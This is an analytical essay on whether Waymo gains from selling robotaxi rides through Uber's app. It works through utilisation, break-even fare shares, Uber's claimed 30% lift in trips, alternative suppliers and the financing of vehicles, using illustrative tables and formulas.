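Uber's main commercial argument to Waymo is that robotaxis make more trips on Uber's app. Waymo gives up part of each fare, so it gains financially only if the extra trips are worth more than Uber's share.

### What an idle car costs

A robotaxi's owner pays for the car whether or not anyone is riding in it. The table uses a hypothetical robotaxi that costs $200 a day to own, insure and park. Each trip brings in $15 and costs $3.75 in electricity, wear and support.

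| Invented robotaxi, per day | 10 trips | 20 trips | 26 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fares | $150 | $300 | $390 |
| Cost of making the trips | $37.50 | $75 | $97.50 |
| Cost of the car | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| Profit or loss | −$87.50 | $25 | $92.50 |

Going from 20 trips to 26 adds 30% to the fares but almost quadruples the profit, because the car costs no more. A small difference in utilisation can therefore decide whether a fleet makes money. Sacra estimated in early 2026 that to become really profitable, Waymo needed cheaper cars and had to raise utilisation, presumably the share of time that the cars spend on paid trips, from about 35% to 55%.

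Other measures can give a different picture of the same car. A car that makes 30 ten-minute trips carries passengers for five hours a day, while one that makes 15 trips of 25 minutes carries them for more than six. The first looks twice as busy by trip count. The result also depends on which cars and days go into the average. During winter storms in January 2026, Uber took robotaxis off its app in Austin, Atlanta and Dallas at its partners' request, and a company could leave such days out. (Uber told investors then that its customers had noticed no real difference, which sits oddly with its later complaint about Waymo's cars disappearing in bad weather.)

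A company can also raise utilisation by offering worse service. It can buy too few cars to meet evening demand, or avoid districts where requests are far apart, as Uber complains in its policy paper, *Unlocking the Promise of Autonomy* (2026).

### The share of the fare that Waymo could afford

Suppose Uber's app brings a car a fraction *u* more trips than Waymo's own app would, and Uber keeps a share *t* of each fare. If fares are the same on both apps, Waymo's revenue is equal when

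(1 + *u*)(1 − *t*) = 1, so *t* = *u*/(1 + *u*).

If Uber brings 30% more trips, Waymo breaks even when Uber's share is 23%. In the table's terms, Uber raises trips from 20 a day to 26. The six extra trips are 23% of the total, but Uber takes its share of all 26, including the 20 that Waymo would have had anyway.

The extra trips also cost money to make. If each trip costs Waymo a fraction *k* of the fare, its earnings are equal when (1 + *u*)(1 − *t* − *k*) = 1 − *k*, which gives

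*t* = (1 − *k*)*u*/(1 + *u*).

At *k* = 25%, the break-even share falls to about 17%, or $2.60 of a $15 fare. The car's daily cost doesn't affect this result because Waymo pays it in both cases.

These formulas compare putting every trip on Uber with putting every trip on Waymo's own app. For a single trip in a car that would otherwise be empty, Waymo gains as long as Uber keeps less than 75% of the fare. If the riders who prefer Waymo book directly from 2028, more of the remaining Uber trips will be ones Waymo would not otherwise get, and Waymo could afford to give Uber a larger share of those fares. A contract with one rate for all hours would make that harder, because it would also apply on busy evenings, when Waymo might not need Uber at all.

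### Riders, depots and the size of the fleet

The formulas so far leave out what Uber saves Waymo on finding riders and on depot work. If these would cost Waymo a fraction *a* of its own app's fares, and Uber pays for them out of its share, the break-even share becomes

*t* = (1 − *k*) − (1 − *k* − *a*)/(1 + *u*).

Suppose finding riders takes 5% of fares and depot work takes 10%. With the earlier figures for *u* and *k*, Waymo could then give Uber 29% of fares instead of 17%. Even if Uber brought no extra trips, Waymo could afford to give it 15%, because Waymo needs those services anyway.

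Waymo could still keep the depot saving while taking its own bookings, as it does with Lyft in Nashville. The cost of finding riders is harder to predict. Waymo spends nothing to win a San Francisco customer who visits Austin and already has its app, but a resident who has always used Uber may need a discount to try Waymo.

Some Uber customers may have come because of Waymo. Uber's *Q4 2025 Earnings Autonomous Vehicles Spotlight* (2026), a document for investors, reports that growth in first-time riders in Austin and Atlanta was nine percentage points higher in the second half of 2025 than in the month before the robotaxis arrived. Growth in trips per rider was three points higher. Uber presents this as proof that robotaxis enlarge its market. But anyone who installed Uber to try a driverless car might well have installed Waymo's app instead, so counting these people among the riders Uber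 brings to Waymo overstates *u*.

The value of *u* also changes with the size of the fleet. In the invented city from Uber's argument about peaks, suppose 40% of requests would come through Waymo's own app and a shared app could offer Waymo's cars every request.

| Robotaxis in the invented city | 200 | 400 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips per car per day, own app | 48 | 27 | 12 |
| Trips per car per day, shared app | 48 | 48 | 27 |
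| Extra trips on the shared app | 0% | 78% | 125% |
| Break-even share, at *k* = 25% | 0% | 33% | 42% |

With 200 cars, Waymo's own app gets enough requests to keep them busy all day, so any fee for using a shared app would be a loss unless it paid for something besides extra trips. A shared app is very valuable with 1,000 cars, although each car on it makes far fewer trips than it would in the smaller fleet. Waymo has been adding both cars and customers, so the value of a shared app in each city depends on which grows faster.

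Robotaxi fleets on Uber are still small. *Uber Earnings* (Szumski, 2026), an analyst's note for the investment research company Morningstar, reports that Uber expected to have 700 robotaxis on its platform at the end of 2026. Szumski worried that a shortage of drivers abroad might force Uber to add robotaxis faster, and that this could hurt its earnings per trip. If so, a few hundred carefully placed cars may produce better results than a few thousand would.

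### Where Uber's 30% comes from

Uber has made several claims about how busy its robotaxis are. Longport's *UBER (Trans)*, a broker's summary of Uber's August 2026 earnings call, reports that companies using Uber often get trips "in the low-to-30s" per car per day, which probably means the low 30s. The summary doesn't specify which companies or cities reach that level, or how often.

The best-known figure comes from Uber, which wrote on 4 February 2026 that it was delivering an estimated 30% or so more trips per vehicle per day in Austin and Atlanta than in "other major AV markets". The accompanying slide labels the comparison group "current 1P deployments", where 1P (first-party) means that the robotaxi company takes the bookings itself. On the *Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2026) the same day, Khosrowshahi said the figure rested on "publicly available data" and called the higher utilisation structural.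 A week later, Axios' *Uber sees opportunity, not threat, in robotaxis* (2026) reported the figure as a lead over "robotaxi-only platforms".

Uber compared two groups of cities, and the result came to be treated as a difference between two ways of selling rides. According to a note on the slide, the figures are estimates for the last quarter of 2025 and compare Austin and Atlanta with a weighted average of San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Uber used filings with the California Public Utilities Commission (the state regulator), data from other companies and outside reports. The Californian filings can't cover Phoenix, so the estimate for that city must depend on the other two sources.

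Uber doesn't give the weights or the number of trips per car for any of the cities, and Waymo hasn't published them either, so outsiders can't check the result.

The 30% is an average across cities that differ widely. Uber estimated that a robotaxi in Los Angeles made about half as many trips a day as one in San Francisco, and less than half as many as one on Uber's network in Austin and Atlanta. By these estimates, Uber's cars were hardly busier than Waymo's in San Francisco, and nearly all of the 30% came from Los Angeles and Phoenix.

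The 30% is a fair estimate of *u* only if Waymo's own app would do as well in Austin as the average of those three cities. It might do worse. Uber argues that San Francisco is unusually good for robotaxis, with a dense, wealthy population, mild weather and short trips, and Austin sprawls more like Los Angeles. But Uber also had few Waymos to fill in Austin and Atlanta, so it could give them the nearest requests and send human drivers to the rest. Some of the resulting advantage is a real benefit of a mixed network, but the rest comes from having few cars and many requests, which could help Waymo's own app too.

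However, Uber said the results had stayed "remarkably stable" as the number of cars and the service areas grew. This is useful evidence that the advantage was not due only to novelty, although each fleet still had only hundreds of cars.

Earlier, in May 2025, Uber told investors that the Waymos in Austin completed more trips a day than 99% of its drivers there. An IBTimes UK headline misreported this as robotaxis being "99% busier". Uber's comparison doesn't show which app keeps robotaxis busier, because a car that stays out all day will easily complete more trips than most drivers. Uber reports in its policy paper that 61% of its drivers and couriers worldwide use the app for less than 20 hours a week, and 85% for less than 40. Waymo's cars also outdo most drivers on Waymo's own app, since Uber's figure of about four drivers displaced by each robotaxi comes from California, where the cars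 use that app.

In February Uber also said it expected "an even greater lift" for robotaxi companies once customers could book a robotaxi directly from its list of ride types. This gives some support to Uber's account that Waymo was responsible for leaving out that option in Austin and Atlanta, though Uber didn't name the cities where it planned to add the option. The expected lift also implies that the cars were still idle some of the time. If they were always busy, requests specifically for a Waymo would only make them drive farther between passengers.

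### San Francisco and Los Angeles

The most recent public figures suggest that Waymo's cars in San Francisco are very busy without Uber. Herger gives figures of 1.4 million rides a month and more than 1,200 cars in the Bay Area. If both describe about the same period, that is an average of up to 38 trips per car per day, more than the "low-to-30s" in Longport's summary.

The figures are much less informative outside San Francisco. Subtracting the San Francisco rides from Waymo's official figure of at least 500,000 rides a week leaves about 180,000 for the other 2,600 cars, or about ten trips per car per day. The real average is probably higher because the official figure is out of date, but Herger's scaled-up estimate can't show how much higher.

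Trip counts may make Waymo's cars in Los Angeles look more idle than they are. Uber estimates that an average ride-hailing trip in San Francisco is about half as long as one in Los Angeles, or even shorter. If Waymo's trips follow the same pattern, a car in Los Angeles that makes half as many trips as one in San Francisco may carry passengers just as many miles. Trips in Austin are probably longer than in San Francisco too, which would make Uber's cars there busier than their trip count suggests.

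Waymo's cars in California have some spare capacity. Sherwood News' *Uber has some autonomous ride hailing lessons for Tesla* cites an analysis of the state regulator's data by The Driverless Digest, which found that the cars still covered roughly 30% of their miles while waiting between trips, although the figure had fallen. If Uber could fill all of those miles, with the same mix of passenger trips and drives to pickups as the rest, the cars would make 43% more trips. That is too optimistic, because some of those miles take cars from quiet districts back to busy ones. But the measure also leaves out some idle time, because cars waiting in parking spaces cover no miles.

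A robotaxi's revenue depends on price as well as trips. Uber estimated that in late 2025 a robotaxi ride cost at least 15% more than an equivalent UberX in San Francisco and about 20% less in Los Angeles. Waymo's rides in Austin and Atlanta cost the same as the ordinary Uber service. The table combines these estimates with the trip counts. The last row assumes that Uber keeps 20% of each fare, an invented figure.

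| Per car, late 2025 | San Francisco | Los Angeles | Austin and Atlanta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips, with San Francisco as 100 | 100 | 50 | Just over 100 |
| Fare, with the local UberX as 100 | At least 115 | 80 | 100 |
| Total fares, in UberX fares | 115 | 40 | 100 |
| Waymo's part, if Uber keeps 20% | 115 | 40 | 80 |

On these figures, a car on Uber brings Waymo twice as much as one in Los Angeles, but about 30% less than one in San Francisco. Uber could keep up to 60% of the fares in Austin and still leave Waymo no worse off than in Los Angeles. To match San Francisco, Uber would have to give Waymo all of the fares plus another 15%. The comparison is rough, since UberX fares differ from city to city and longer trips cost more. But the answer depends heavily on which of the two cities Austin would resemble if Waymo sold rides there itself.

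All of these price estimates come from Uber, which wants to show that robotaxi companies do badly on their own. Uber also told investors that the cars in San Francisco were "starving for demand" in quiet hours and that spending on promotions had risen steadily through 2025. The high fares there weaken that argument, because people were paying extra for a driverless car often enough to keep it as busy as one on Uber.

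### Waiting times

Uber estimated that riders in Austin and Atlanta waited about 25% less for a robotaxi than riders in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. It also said that in San Francisco, average waits were at least 25% longer for a robotaxi than for an Uber.

The San Francisco comparison is better evidence on Waymo's choice, because riders in the same city were choosing between the two apps. In that comparison, Waymo's app had a disadvantage in late 2025 but still attracted riders at higher prices. In the comparison between cities, waits may be short simply because Uber offers a Waymo only when one is close. Riders who were farther away got a human driver, so the average excludes the longer time they would have waited for a Waymo.

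### What is lost by dividing riders between apps

Splitting riders and cars between two apps wastes some capacity, because one app can have a spare car while the other has a rider waiting. A simple calculation suggests that random variation in demand causes little of this waste in a large city. Suppose two apps with separate fleets each receive an average of 100 requests an hour, arriving at random, and each car makes two trips an hour. To have enough cars in all but the busiest 2% or 3% of hours, each app needs about 60, or 120 in total. A shared fleet would need about 114, or 5% fewer. In a small market with only ten requests an hour on each app, a shared fleet would need about 11% fewer cars.

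Separate fleets also mean longer drives to each rider. If Waymo and Uber split today's cars evenly, the average distance from a rider to the nearest car in each fleet would grow by 41%. With a two-minute pickup and a 20-minute trip, that would add less than a minute, and a busy car would make about 4% fewer trips.

Together these effects come to less than a third of the advantage Uber reports. The rest would have to come from Uber's larger number of customers, from human drivers who cover peak demand and awkward trips, or from differences between the cities. A shared fleet like Nashville's would avoid only the losses from dividing the cars.

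### Waymo's share of trips

Waymo accounted for about 20% of Uber's rides in Austin soon after the service opened there in 2025, according to third-party data cited by Bloomberg and repeated in Sacra's *Uber as marketplace for robotaxis*. Sacra considers this much faster growth than a new app could have achieved. It gives no figure for Atlanta.

According to figures Donnelly relayed, Waymo's own app reached about 22% of all rides in the part of San Francisco it serves. The Austin percentage is a share of Uber's rides alone, so the two aren't directly comparable. If Uber had 70% of the Austin market (an invented figure), 20% of its rides would be 14% of the total.

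Still, Waymo reached that level within weeks and with about 100 cars at most, whereas the San Francisco figure came well after the launch. This is good evidence that Uber can find riders for a new fleet right away, but weaker evidence that Waymo still needs Uber. The share of trips a fleet can serve depends mainly on how many cars it has, and 100 cars can't serve a large share of a big city's trips on any app.

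Uber wrote in its policy paper that its drivers in San Francisco and Los Angeles were less busy and earned less per hour in 2025, and it blamed competition from apps that offer only robotaxis, such as Waymo's. But in February it had told investors that its trips in San Francisco were growing faster than in the rest of the country. Both can be true if the number of drivers grew faster than the number of trips, but then robotaxis would not be the only reason that drivers were less busy.

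### Who called the terms unsustainable

Waymo and Uber have not disclosed how they divide the fares. The Financial Times reported in July that one side thought the partnership had "unsustainable financial terms", and the Milwaukee Sun's retelling attributes that view to Uber. The article also quotes an unnamed person saying the companies were "pursuing diverging objectives".

If Uber is the unhappy party, its share may be well below what Waymo could afford to pay, and Waymo may not be leaving because Uber charged too much. Uber might even lose money on the rides. For example, if a rider pays $15 and Uber owes Waymo $12, then spends $3 on depot work and $1 on payments and support, Uber loses $1 a trip. The contract might also guarantee Waymo a fixed payment for each car. Uber would then bear the cost of idle hours, and Waymo would have little reason to care about *u*. These are guesses, but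 each would explain the complaint.

Uber's executives had been more positive in public, though not consistently. In November 2025 Khosrowshahi said that "AV is not profitable today" and would not be for a few years, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Uber (UBER)*. On the February 2026 call, he said that Uber was getting "good positive margins" from robotaxis and that these margins were fair to both sides. He may have meant that a ride can bring in more than it directly costs, even while the robotaxi business as a whole loses money. He also spoke of deals that Uber was "striking right now", whereas the Waymo deal dates from 2024. Uber may have negotiated better terms with newer partners and found the older contract hard to defend.

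The sums are small for now. If 500 cars in the two cities each make 20 trips a day at $15, riders pay about $55 million a year, and ten percentage points of the fare are worth $5.5 million. Uber's adjusted earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation were $8.7 billion in 2025. Uber can almost certainly sustain the terms at that scale, so the complaint makes more sense as a warning about a much larger fleet, or as an opening position for the talks on what happens after May 2028.

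In those talks, Waymo may want to pay Uber less, while Uber wants to earn more. If Waymo's own app fills its cars in the first months of 2028, the most it can sensibly pay Uber will fall, perhaps to little more than the cost of the depot work. If the cars sit idle as often as Uber says they do in Los Angeles, Uber could ask for a larger share than it gets today and Waymo would still gain by accepting.

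## Whether Uber can replace Waymo's cars, and who pays for them

Uber's bargaining power in those talks also depends on whether it has other robotaxis to put in Austin and Atlanta. Uber counts more than 30 partners in autonomous technology, but some make delivery robots or drones, and Technopolis News noted that not all have begun commercial service. In August, Khosrowshahi told investors that robotaxis were live on Uber in seven cities and would be in 15 by the end of the year. He did not say how many of the seven still had safety drivers.

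### Suppliers at work and suppliers under contract

The table lists Uber's main robotaxi suppliers. The launches due in 2026 are those Khosrowshahi listed on Uber's August call. A dash means Uber gave no number of cars for that supplier on the call.

| Supplier | Where on Uber | Stage in early December 2026 | Cars promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Austin, Atlanta | Driverless rides | Current fleet, until at least May 2028 |
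| Zoox | Las Vegas | Driverless rides since November; Los Angeles due in 2027 | — |
| Motional | Las Vegas | Driverless rides since December | — |
| WeRide | Abu Dhabi | Rides, some with a specialist on board | — |
| Avride | Dallas | Rides since 2025; use of safety drivers unclear | — |
| Wayve | London, Tokyo | Launches due in 2026, with supervised cars in London | — |
| Baidu | London, Dubai | London launch due in 2026 | — |
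| Pony.ai and Verne | Zagreb | Launch due in 2026 | — |
| Nuro and Lucid | San Francisco Bay Area | Driverless tests since November | At least 35,000, over several years |
| Nvidia | Los Angeles, San Francisco | Launches due in 2027 | — |
| Rivian | San Francisco, Miami | Launches due in 2028 | Up to 50,000, the first 10,000 from 2028 |
| Waabi | Not announced | No launch date | At least 25,000, no date |

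Uber's deals with Lucid, Rivian and Waabi cover up to 110,000 cars, more than nine-tenths of the roughly 120,000 that Uber says its partners have committed to its network. As of November, none of the cars from these three deals was carrying the public for Uber.

"Committed" is also imprecise here. Uber has promised to buy at least 35,000 Gravity SUVs from Lucid, up from 20,000 in the original deal, according to Electrek's *Uber turns on Waymo as it pours $10B+ into owning robotaxi alternatives*. Lucid makes the cars and Nuro provides the self-driving system. Rivian's agreement, by contrast, is for "up to" 50,000 R2s, so the final number could be lower.

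Waabi is the hardest to assess. According to *Waabi raises up to $1 billion and partners with Uber* (Kahn, 2026), the Canadian company worked only on self-driving trucks until this year, and in January the trucks its software drove in Texas still had safety drivers. Its founder, Raquel Urtasun, who once led Uber's self-driving research, said the robotaxis would arrive "super fast" but would not say where or when. She argues that the same AI model can drive a truck or a car, which would save Waabi a lot of work if that proves true on city streets.

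The companies already carrying Uber's customers have smaller fleets. Zoox started with a limited number of cars in one city, according to *Uber Quit Building Robotaxis. Now It Wants Every Robotaxi on Uber* (Singh, 2026). Nevada has given it a permit for up to 1,000 cars, but Zoox would still have to build that many. Motional, which Hyundai backs, removed the safety drivers from its cars on Uber only in December. *Motional, Uber launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas* (Focal News, 2026) called this the company's first commercial driverless service.

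Yildirim (2026), in *‘They’ve Had Their Fair Share of Issues’*, wrote that Uber planned to operate robotaxis in 28 cities by the end of 2028. In the transcript of the call, Khosrowshahi gives that number for cars using Nvidia's technology alone. The transcript is probably right, because a total of 28 would be a modest goal for a company expecting 15 cities in 2026 and "many, many more" in 2027. That would make the Nvidia target very ambitious, since those cars have yet to launch on Uber in any city.

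### How many of the 700 cars are Waymo's

With its results on 4 November, Uber forecast about 700 fully driverless vehicles on its app by the end of 2026 and "over 2,000 in 2027", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Uber (UBER) Climbs 4.4% on Q3 2026 Earnings Report Day* (2026). Trader-Zeitung's *Kommerzielle Skalierung* (2026) treats the second figure as a target for the end of 2027, which makes sense because the first is also a year-end figure.

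Uber did not divide either number among its suppliers, but most of the 700 must be Waymo's, because Waymo already has more than 500 cars in Austin and Atlanta. If Waymo keeps them there, it will supply over 70% of Uber's driverless cars at the end of the year, and all other suppliers will provide fewer than 200. Waymo has about 4,000 cars in total, or at least 20 for every driverless car that Uber gets from other suppliers.

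The other suppliers' cars are also scattered. If Uber reaches 15 cities, the 13 other than Austin and Atlanta will have an average of about 15 driverless cars each. Some will also have cars with safety drivers, which Uber doesn't include in the 700.

For January 2028, the important number is how many of the 2,000 cars will not be Waymo's. If Waymo's fleets in the two cities stay at about 500 cars combined, the other suppliers will need to provide 1,500, more than seven times as many as they have now. If Waymo doubles its fleets to 1,000, they will need to provide only 1,000. Waymo may well add cars in 2027 to prepare for its own bookings, and until January 2028 passengers in Austin and Atlanta can book those cars only through Uber. Uber could therefore meet its target partly with cars that Waymo intends to use for itself.

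Even 1,500 cars would be less than 40% of the fleet Waymo already has. But Uber would depend less on Waymo. It would lose a quarter of its driverless fleet if Waymo left in May 2028 with 500 of the 2,000 cars, compared with more than two-thirds if Waymo left today.

Uber's forecast for 2027 deserves more trust than the larger fleet numbers, because it is close and investors can check it. In April, S&P Global (2026) wrote that Uber intended to have 100,000 autonomous vehicles by 2027, which is 50 times what Uber now expects. S&P Global may have mistaken the start date of a longer expansion for its end date. Uber's contracts suggest that it will have tens of thousands of cars at some point after the start of 2028, but the first 10,000 from Rivian are due only from that year, and in San Francisco and Miami rather than Austin or Atlanta.

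### Who could serve Austin and Atlanta

According to Transport Topics, Uber's spokesperson said in July that the company "will be prepared" to launch with other suppliers in the two cities, but did not name any.

Avride seems the most likely choice for Austin. It already works with Uber in Dallas, under an agreement that covers several other American cities, and has experience with Texas roads and regulators. Nuro and Lucid have far more cars on order, but they are starting in the Bay Area and would have to be ready for a second or third market within a year. Waabi has experience in Texas with its trucks, though mostly on highways. Atlanta has no obvious candidate. The nearest city on Uber's list is Miami, where Rivian's cars are not due until 2028.

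Zoox and Motional could expand beyond Las Vegas, but Los Angeles is the only other city that Zoox and Uber have announced together. Cars with Nvidia's technology might reach Austin or Atlanta as part of the 28 cities, most of which Khosrowshahi did not name. Uber is using WeRide, Baidu and Pony.ai in the Middle East and Europe, but he did not include any of them in his list of American launches.

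A new supplier would also need time to build a fleet. Waymo took about 13 months to reach 300 cars in Austin. At that pace, a company that opened there in January 2028 would reach 300 cars in early 2029, about nine months after Waymo's contract with Uber can end. It might grow faster because Uber already has depots and staff in the city, or slower because most of Uber's other suppliers won't have the years of driverless service that Waymo had when it arrived.

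If the contract allows tests without passengers, a supplier could map Austin's streets and train its staff before January 2028, then open with a useful number of cars. If it doesn't, Uber will lose most of the four months in which it can offer both Waymo's cars and another supplier's.

Uber can cover a shortage with human drivers. It estimates that each robotaxi displaces four drivers, so it would need about 2,000 drivers to replace 500 Waymos. Most riders would still get a car, but Uber would risk losing those who now prefer a driverless ride. In Austin, they will have at least two other places to get one.

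Waymo's app will be one of Uber's robotaxi competitors in Austin, and Tesla is the other. Tesla opened a limited robotaxi service there in June 2025, at first with safety monitors in the passenger seats, and began giving some rides without them in January 2026, as Kahn reported. Tesla makes the cars and the software and takes the bookings itself, so it doesn't need Uber to launch. Tesla and Uber can compete for riders in Austin before Waymo's exclusivity ends.

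Las Vegas offers the best preview of what Uber would face if Waymo left its app. Uber has two driverless suppliers there, Zoox and Motional, while Waymo takes its own bookings and is opening its service gradually. If Uber keeps its share of rides once Waymo's service is fully open, its claim that it can do without Waymo will be much more credible. But the results may not carry over to Atlanta, because Las Vegas has so many tourists, who are likely to open whichever app they use at home.

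### Who buys the cars

Uber can afford to replace 500 Waymos, but too few companies have software that can drive that many cars safely in Austin and Atlanta with nobody at the wheel. Khosrowshahi said that the Lucid robotaxi should cost $70,000 to $80,000. At $75,000 each, 500 would cost $37.5 million, which is less than two days of Uber's free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment).

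Cars become a serious expense when there are tens of thousands of them, and under the asset-light model Uber leaves that expense to others. Waymo and Zoox suit that model very well, because Alphabet and Amazon can pay for their cars. A young software company usually can't buy thousands of vehicles, and a carmaker may not want to build a special version of a car before someone has ordered it. On the August call, Krishnamurthy described two ways Uber addresses these problems.

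One is to buy shares in the software companies. Uber usually invests in stages, as the supplier reaches agreed milestones. Krishnamurthy said these investments let Uber see what its suppliers are planning and put it at the "front of the line" when their technology is ready. For every dollar Uber has put in, he said, its partners have raised another $2.50 elsewhere, though some of those investors would presumably have come anyway.

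The other is to support the physical business, by paying for depots and fleet operations or by promising to buy a certain number of vehicles from a carmaker. Uber has made Lucid such a promise, which Khosrowshahi called a big order with guaranteed volume. It lets Lucid plan production, but it also obliges Uber to take cars that Nuro's software might not be ready to drive.

Uber doesn't want to own all these cars for good. In August it was talking to outside investors about sharing the cost, and Krishnamurthy said it was "very, very actively" looking at ways to do so. For example, an investment fund might buy the cars and receive part of what they earn. Uber's remaining risk would depend on what it had to promise the fund.

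Suppose a $75,000 car lasts five years and is then worth nothing. Ignoring interest, it costs about $41 a day. Suppose also that the car earns its owner $60 a day in a strong market and $20 in a weak one, after running costs, the software company's fee and Uber's usual share of the fares. All of these figures except the price are invented. The table compares three arrangements. Under the guarantee, Uber promises the fund $45 a day and keeps anything above that.

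| Result per car per day | Strong market | Weak market |
|---|---|---|
| Fund owns the car, no guarantee: fund | $19 | −$21 |
| Fund owns the car, no guarantee: Uber | $0 | $0 |
| Fund owns the car, with guarantee: fund | $4 | $4 |
| Fund owns the car, with guarantee: Uber | $15 | −$25 |
| Uber owns the car: Uber | $19 | −$21 |

With the guarantee, Uber doesn't have to pay $75,000 for the car, but in a weak market Uber loses slightly more than if it had bought the car. A loss of $25 per car per day on 50,000 cars would come to about $456 million a year. A fund that believed Uber's figures on how busy robotaxis are might accept the cars without a guarantee, but a cautious fund would probably want protection because a robotaxi is harder to resell than an ordinary car. If Nuro failed, a Lucid with Nuro's equipment might be worth much less to anyone else.

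### The conditions on $10 billion

In August, Uber wrote that it expected to commit more than $10 billion "over the coming years" to shares in suppliers, infrastructure and vehicle orders. In the spring, Electrek had described the sum as committed to owning a fleet, with about $2.5 billion for shares and $7.5 billion for vehicles. Uber's wording is much less definite than Electrek's and sets no end date, and several of the largest payments depend on what the suppliers achieve.

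Uber's investment of up to $250 million in Waabi, on top of what it put into the company's $750 million funding round, depends on robotaxi deployment milestones. Uber could also invest up to $1.25 billion in Rivian. If these companies fall behind, Uber can keep part of its money but will be short of the cars it was counting on.

The $7.5 billion may not pay for all 120,000 vehicles on order. It comes to $62,500 per vehicle, less than the expected price of a Lucid. Rivian's R2 should be cheaper, which would lower the average price, and the suppliers or outside investors may pay for some of the cars. Uber has also set aside $100 million for charging stations, and its AV Labs team runs hundreds of sensor-equipped cars that collect driving data for its suppliers.

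Uber can afford this, although it has other uses for the money. It generated $10.1 billion of free cash flow in the year to June and aims to spend about half of that on share buybacks. It has also agreed to buy Delivery Hero, a food delivery company, partly with borrowed money, and expects to complete the purchase in the second half of 2027, just before exclusivity ends in Austin and Atlanta. Assuming Uber spread $10 billion of robotaxi spending evenly over five years, it would spend about $2 billion a year, or two-fifths of the free cash flow left after buybacks.

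Krishnamurthy said in November that Uber would apply strict criteria to its investments in autonomous driving, according to ABC Bourse's *Uber dépasse les attentes de Wall Street* (2026). Those criteria should reassure shareholders who worry about waste, but they could also slow the growth of the fleet meant to make Uber independent of Waymo, because the suppliers that most need Uber's money are the least proven.

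Trouble at a supplier such as Lucid can also hurt Uber. On the August call, an analyst asked whether Lucid could deliver the cars after recent bad news about the company. Khosrowshahi replied that Lucid's new chief executive was making tough but necessary cuts and that Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund was supporting the company. The fund's support makes a sudden collapse of Lucid less likely. But the fund is also a large shareholder in Uber with a representative on Uber's board, and it benefits when Uber orders more Lucids.

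Uber's shares in suppliers can also lose value. In the third quarter of 2026, Uber recorded a pre-tax loss of $476 million on its holdings in other companies, which cut its net income to $512 million, according to secwatch.observer's *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026). It had gained $1.6 billion on its holdings in the previous quarter. These holdings were worth $12.5 billion in June, far more than Uber's planned robotaxi stakes, so the loss may have had little to do with robotaxis. But Uber's profits will vary more as it buys more shares in suppliers.

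### What analysts and shareholders made of it

Szumski, the Morningstar analyst, considers asset-light partnerships the most desirable way for Uber to offer robotaxis. He wrote in November that because Waymo kept entering new cities alone, Uber was more likely to have to finance vehicles itself and hold them on its balance sheet. Waymo brings its own cars, so Uber can work with it without buying any. If Uber has to turn to companies that have only software, it will often have to buy the cars itself until outside investors agree to do so.

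Szumski still valued Uber at $76 a share, a little above its price that day, and kept that estimate after the results. He sees the change as a risk to Uber's profits but not to its survival. Morningstar rated the uncertainty around its estimate "very high", partly because nobody knows how many cars Uber will end up owning.

S&P Global was more optimistic. It expected Uber's operating expenses to fall as its robotaxi fleet matured, improving profitability despite the cost of owning and maintaining vehicles. It also suggested that Uber could use its data to reduce the time cars spend empty between passengers and during quiet hours. Both effects are plausible, but Waymo's costs should also fall as its fleet matures, and Waymo can spread them over about 4,000 cars. S&P Global gave a reason to think that owning robotaxis can be profitable, but it did not show that Uber would do better by owning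 them than by leaving that to others, the comparison that worries Szumski.

Uber's share price is a poor guide to which of them is right. The shares fell by as much as 4.9%, to $65.56, on 24 July, the day Waymo's notice became public. The news very probably caused most of the fall, because it came out during trading hours and concerned Uber directly. Transport Topics noted that the shares had dropped almost every time Waymo announced a new city without Uber, and by then they had lost nearly a fifth of their value since January.

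Uber's shares were up about 4.4% at $71.26 in the middle of the afternoon on 4 November. Uber had published its quarterly results that morning, with bookings up 20% and the new forecast for robotaxis, and the Bloomberg interview in which Mawakana spoke kindly of Uber came out the same day. Any of these could have moved the price.

24/7 Wall St. counted Uber's adjusted earnings of 88 cents a share as a miss because it had expected 90 cents, while ABC Bourse counted them as a success against a forecast of 86 cents. Tessier (2026), in *Uber : les robotaxis en renfort face au ralentissement*, credited food delivery for the good quarter and said that ride-hailing had slowed. Investors who bought Uber's shares that day may have done so because of food delivery.

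On 27 October, three months after the notice and a week before the results, Uber's shares closed at $65.78, slightly below their closing price on 24 July. Uber's assurances in August about its other suppliers had not produced a lasting recovery from the July fall. Worry about Waymo may not have kept the price down the whole time, though, since plenty of other news affects a company of Uber's size.

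### Whether successful suppliers would leave too

If Uber's plan works and one of its suppliers becomes as good as Waymo, that supplier could open its own app, as Waymo did, and Uber would have paid to create another competitor. A commenter on Electrek's article raised the same concern, asking what would stop Lucid from operating without Uber once it had collected enough data.

Lucid is one of the suppliers least able to leave, because it makes the cars but Nuro makes the system that drives them. Nuro could not easily leave either, because it would need another supplier of cars and would have to leave behind any vehicles owned by Uber or a fund working with Uber. If Nuro left, Uber couldn't carry passengers in those cars until another company had adapted its own software to them. Each company needs the other two, so all three have a reason to stay.

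Waymo, by contrast, had the software, the cars, an app and a rich parent company, so it could leave Uber without losing anything essential. Zoox also has all four.

Rivian may be more of a risk than Lucid. Khosrowshahi described its robotaxi as "full-stack", meaning Rivian develops both the vehicle and the software. Rivian is also due to supply up to 50,000 of the 120,000 cars promised to Uber, more than any other company. It has no ride-hailing customers today and will need Uber's orders to reach large-scale production. But once it has 10,000 robotaxis working well in San Francisco and Miami, it may find other buyers for the next 40,000 or start its own service.

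Uber owns 11.5% of Lucid and has a seat on Waabi's board, but this gives it limited protection if either company launches its own app. A minority shareholder normally can't prevent a launch, and a director has to consider the company's interests as well as Uber's. Gains on the shares would at least offset some of Uber's loss. If a supplier became $10 billion more valuable by going independent, an 11.5% stake would gain $1.15 billion.

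Milestone payments give Waabi a good reason to put robotaxis on Uber until it has earned the full $250 million, and less reason afterwards. A contract can also keep particular cars on Uber for years, as Waymo's does until May 2028. But unless the contract also forbids the supplier from taking its own bookings, the supplier can put its next cars on its own app. Even exclusivity can have an end date, as Uber's agreement with Waymo shows. Krishnamurthy's phrase "front of the line" implies that Uber won't be the only company in line.

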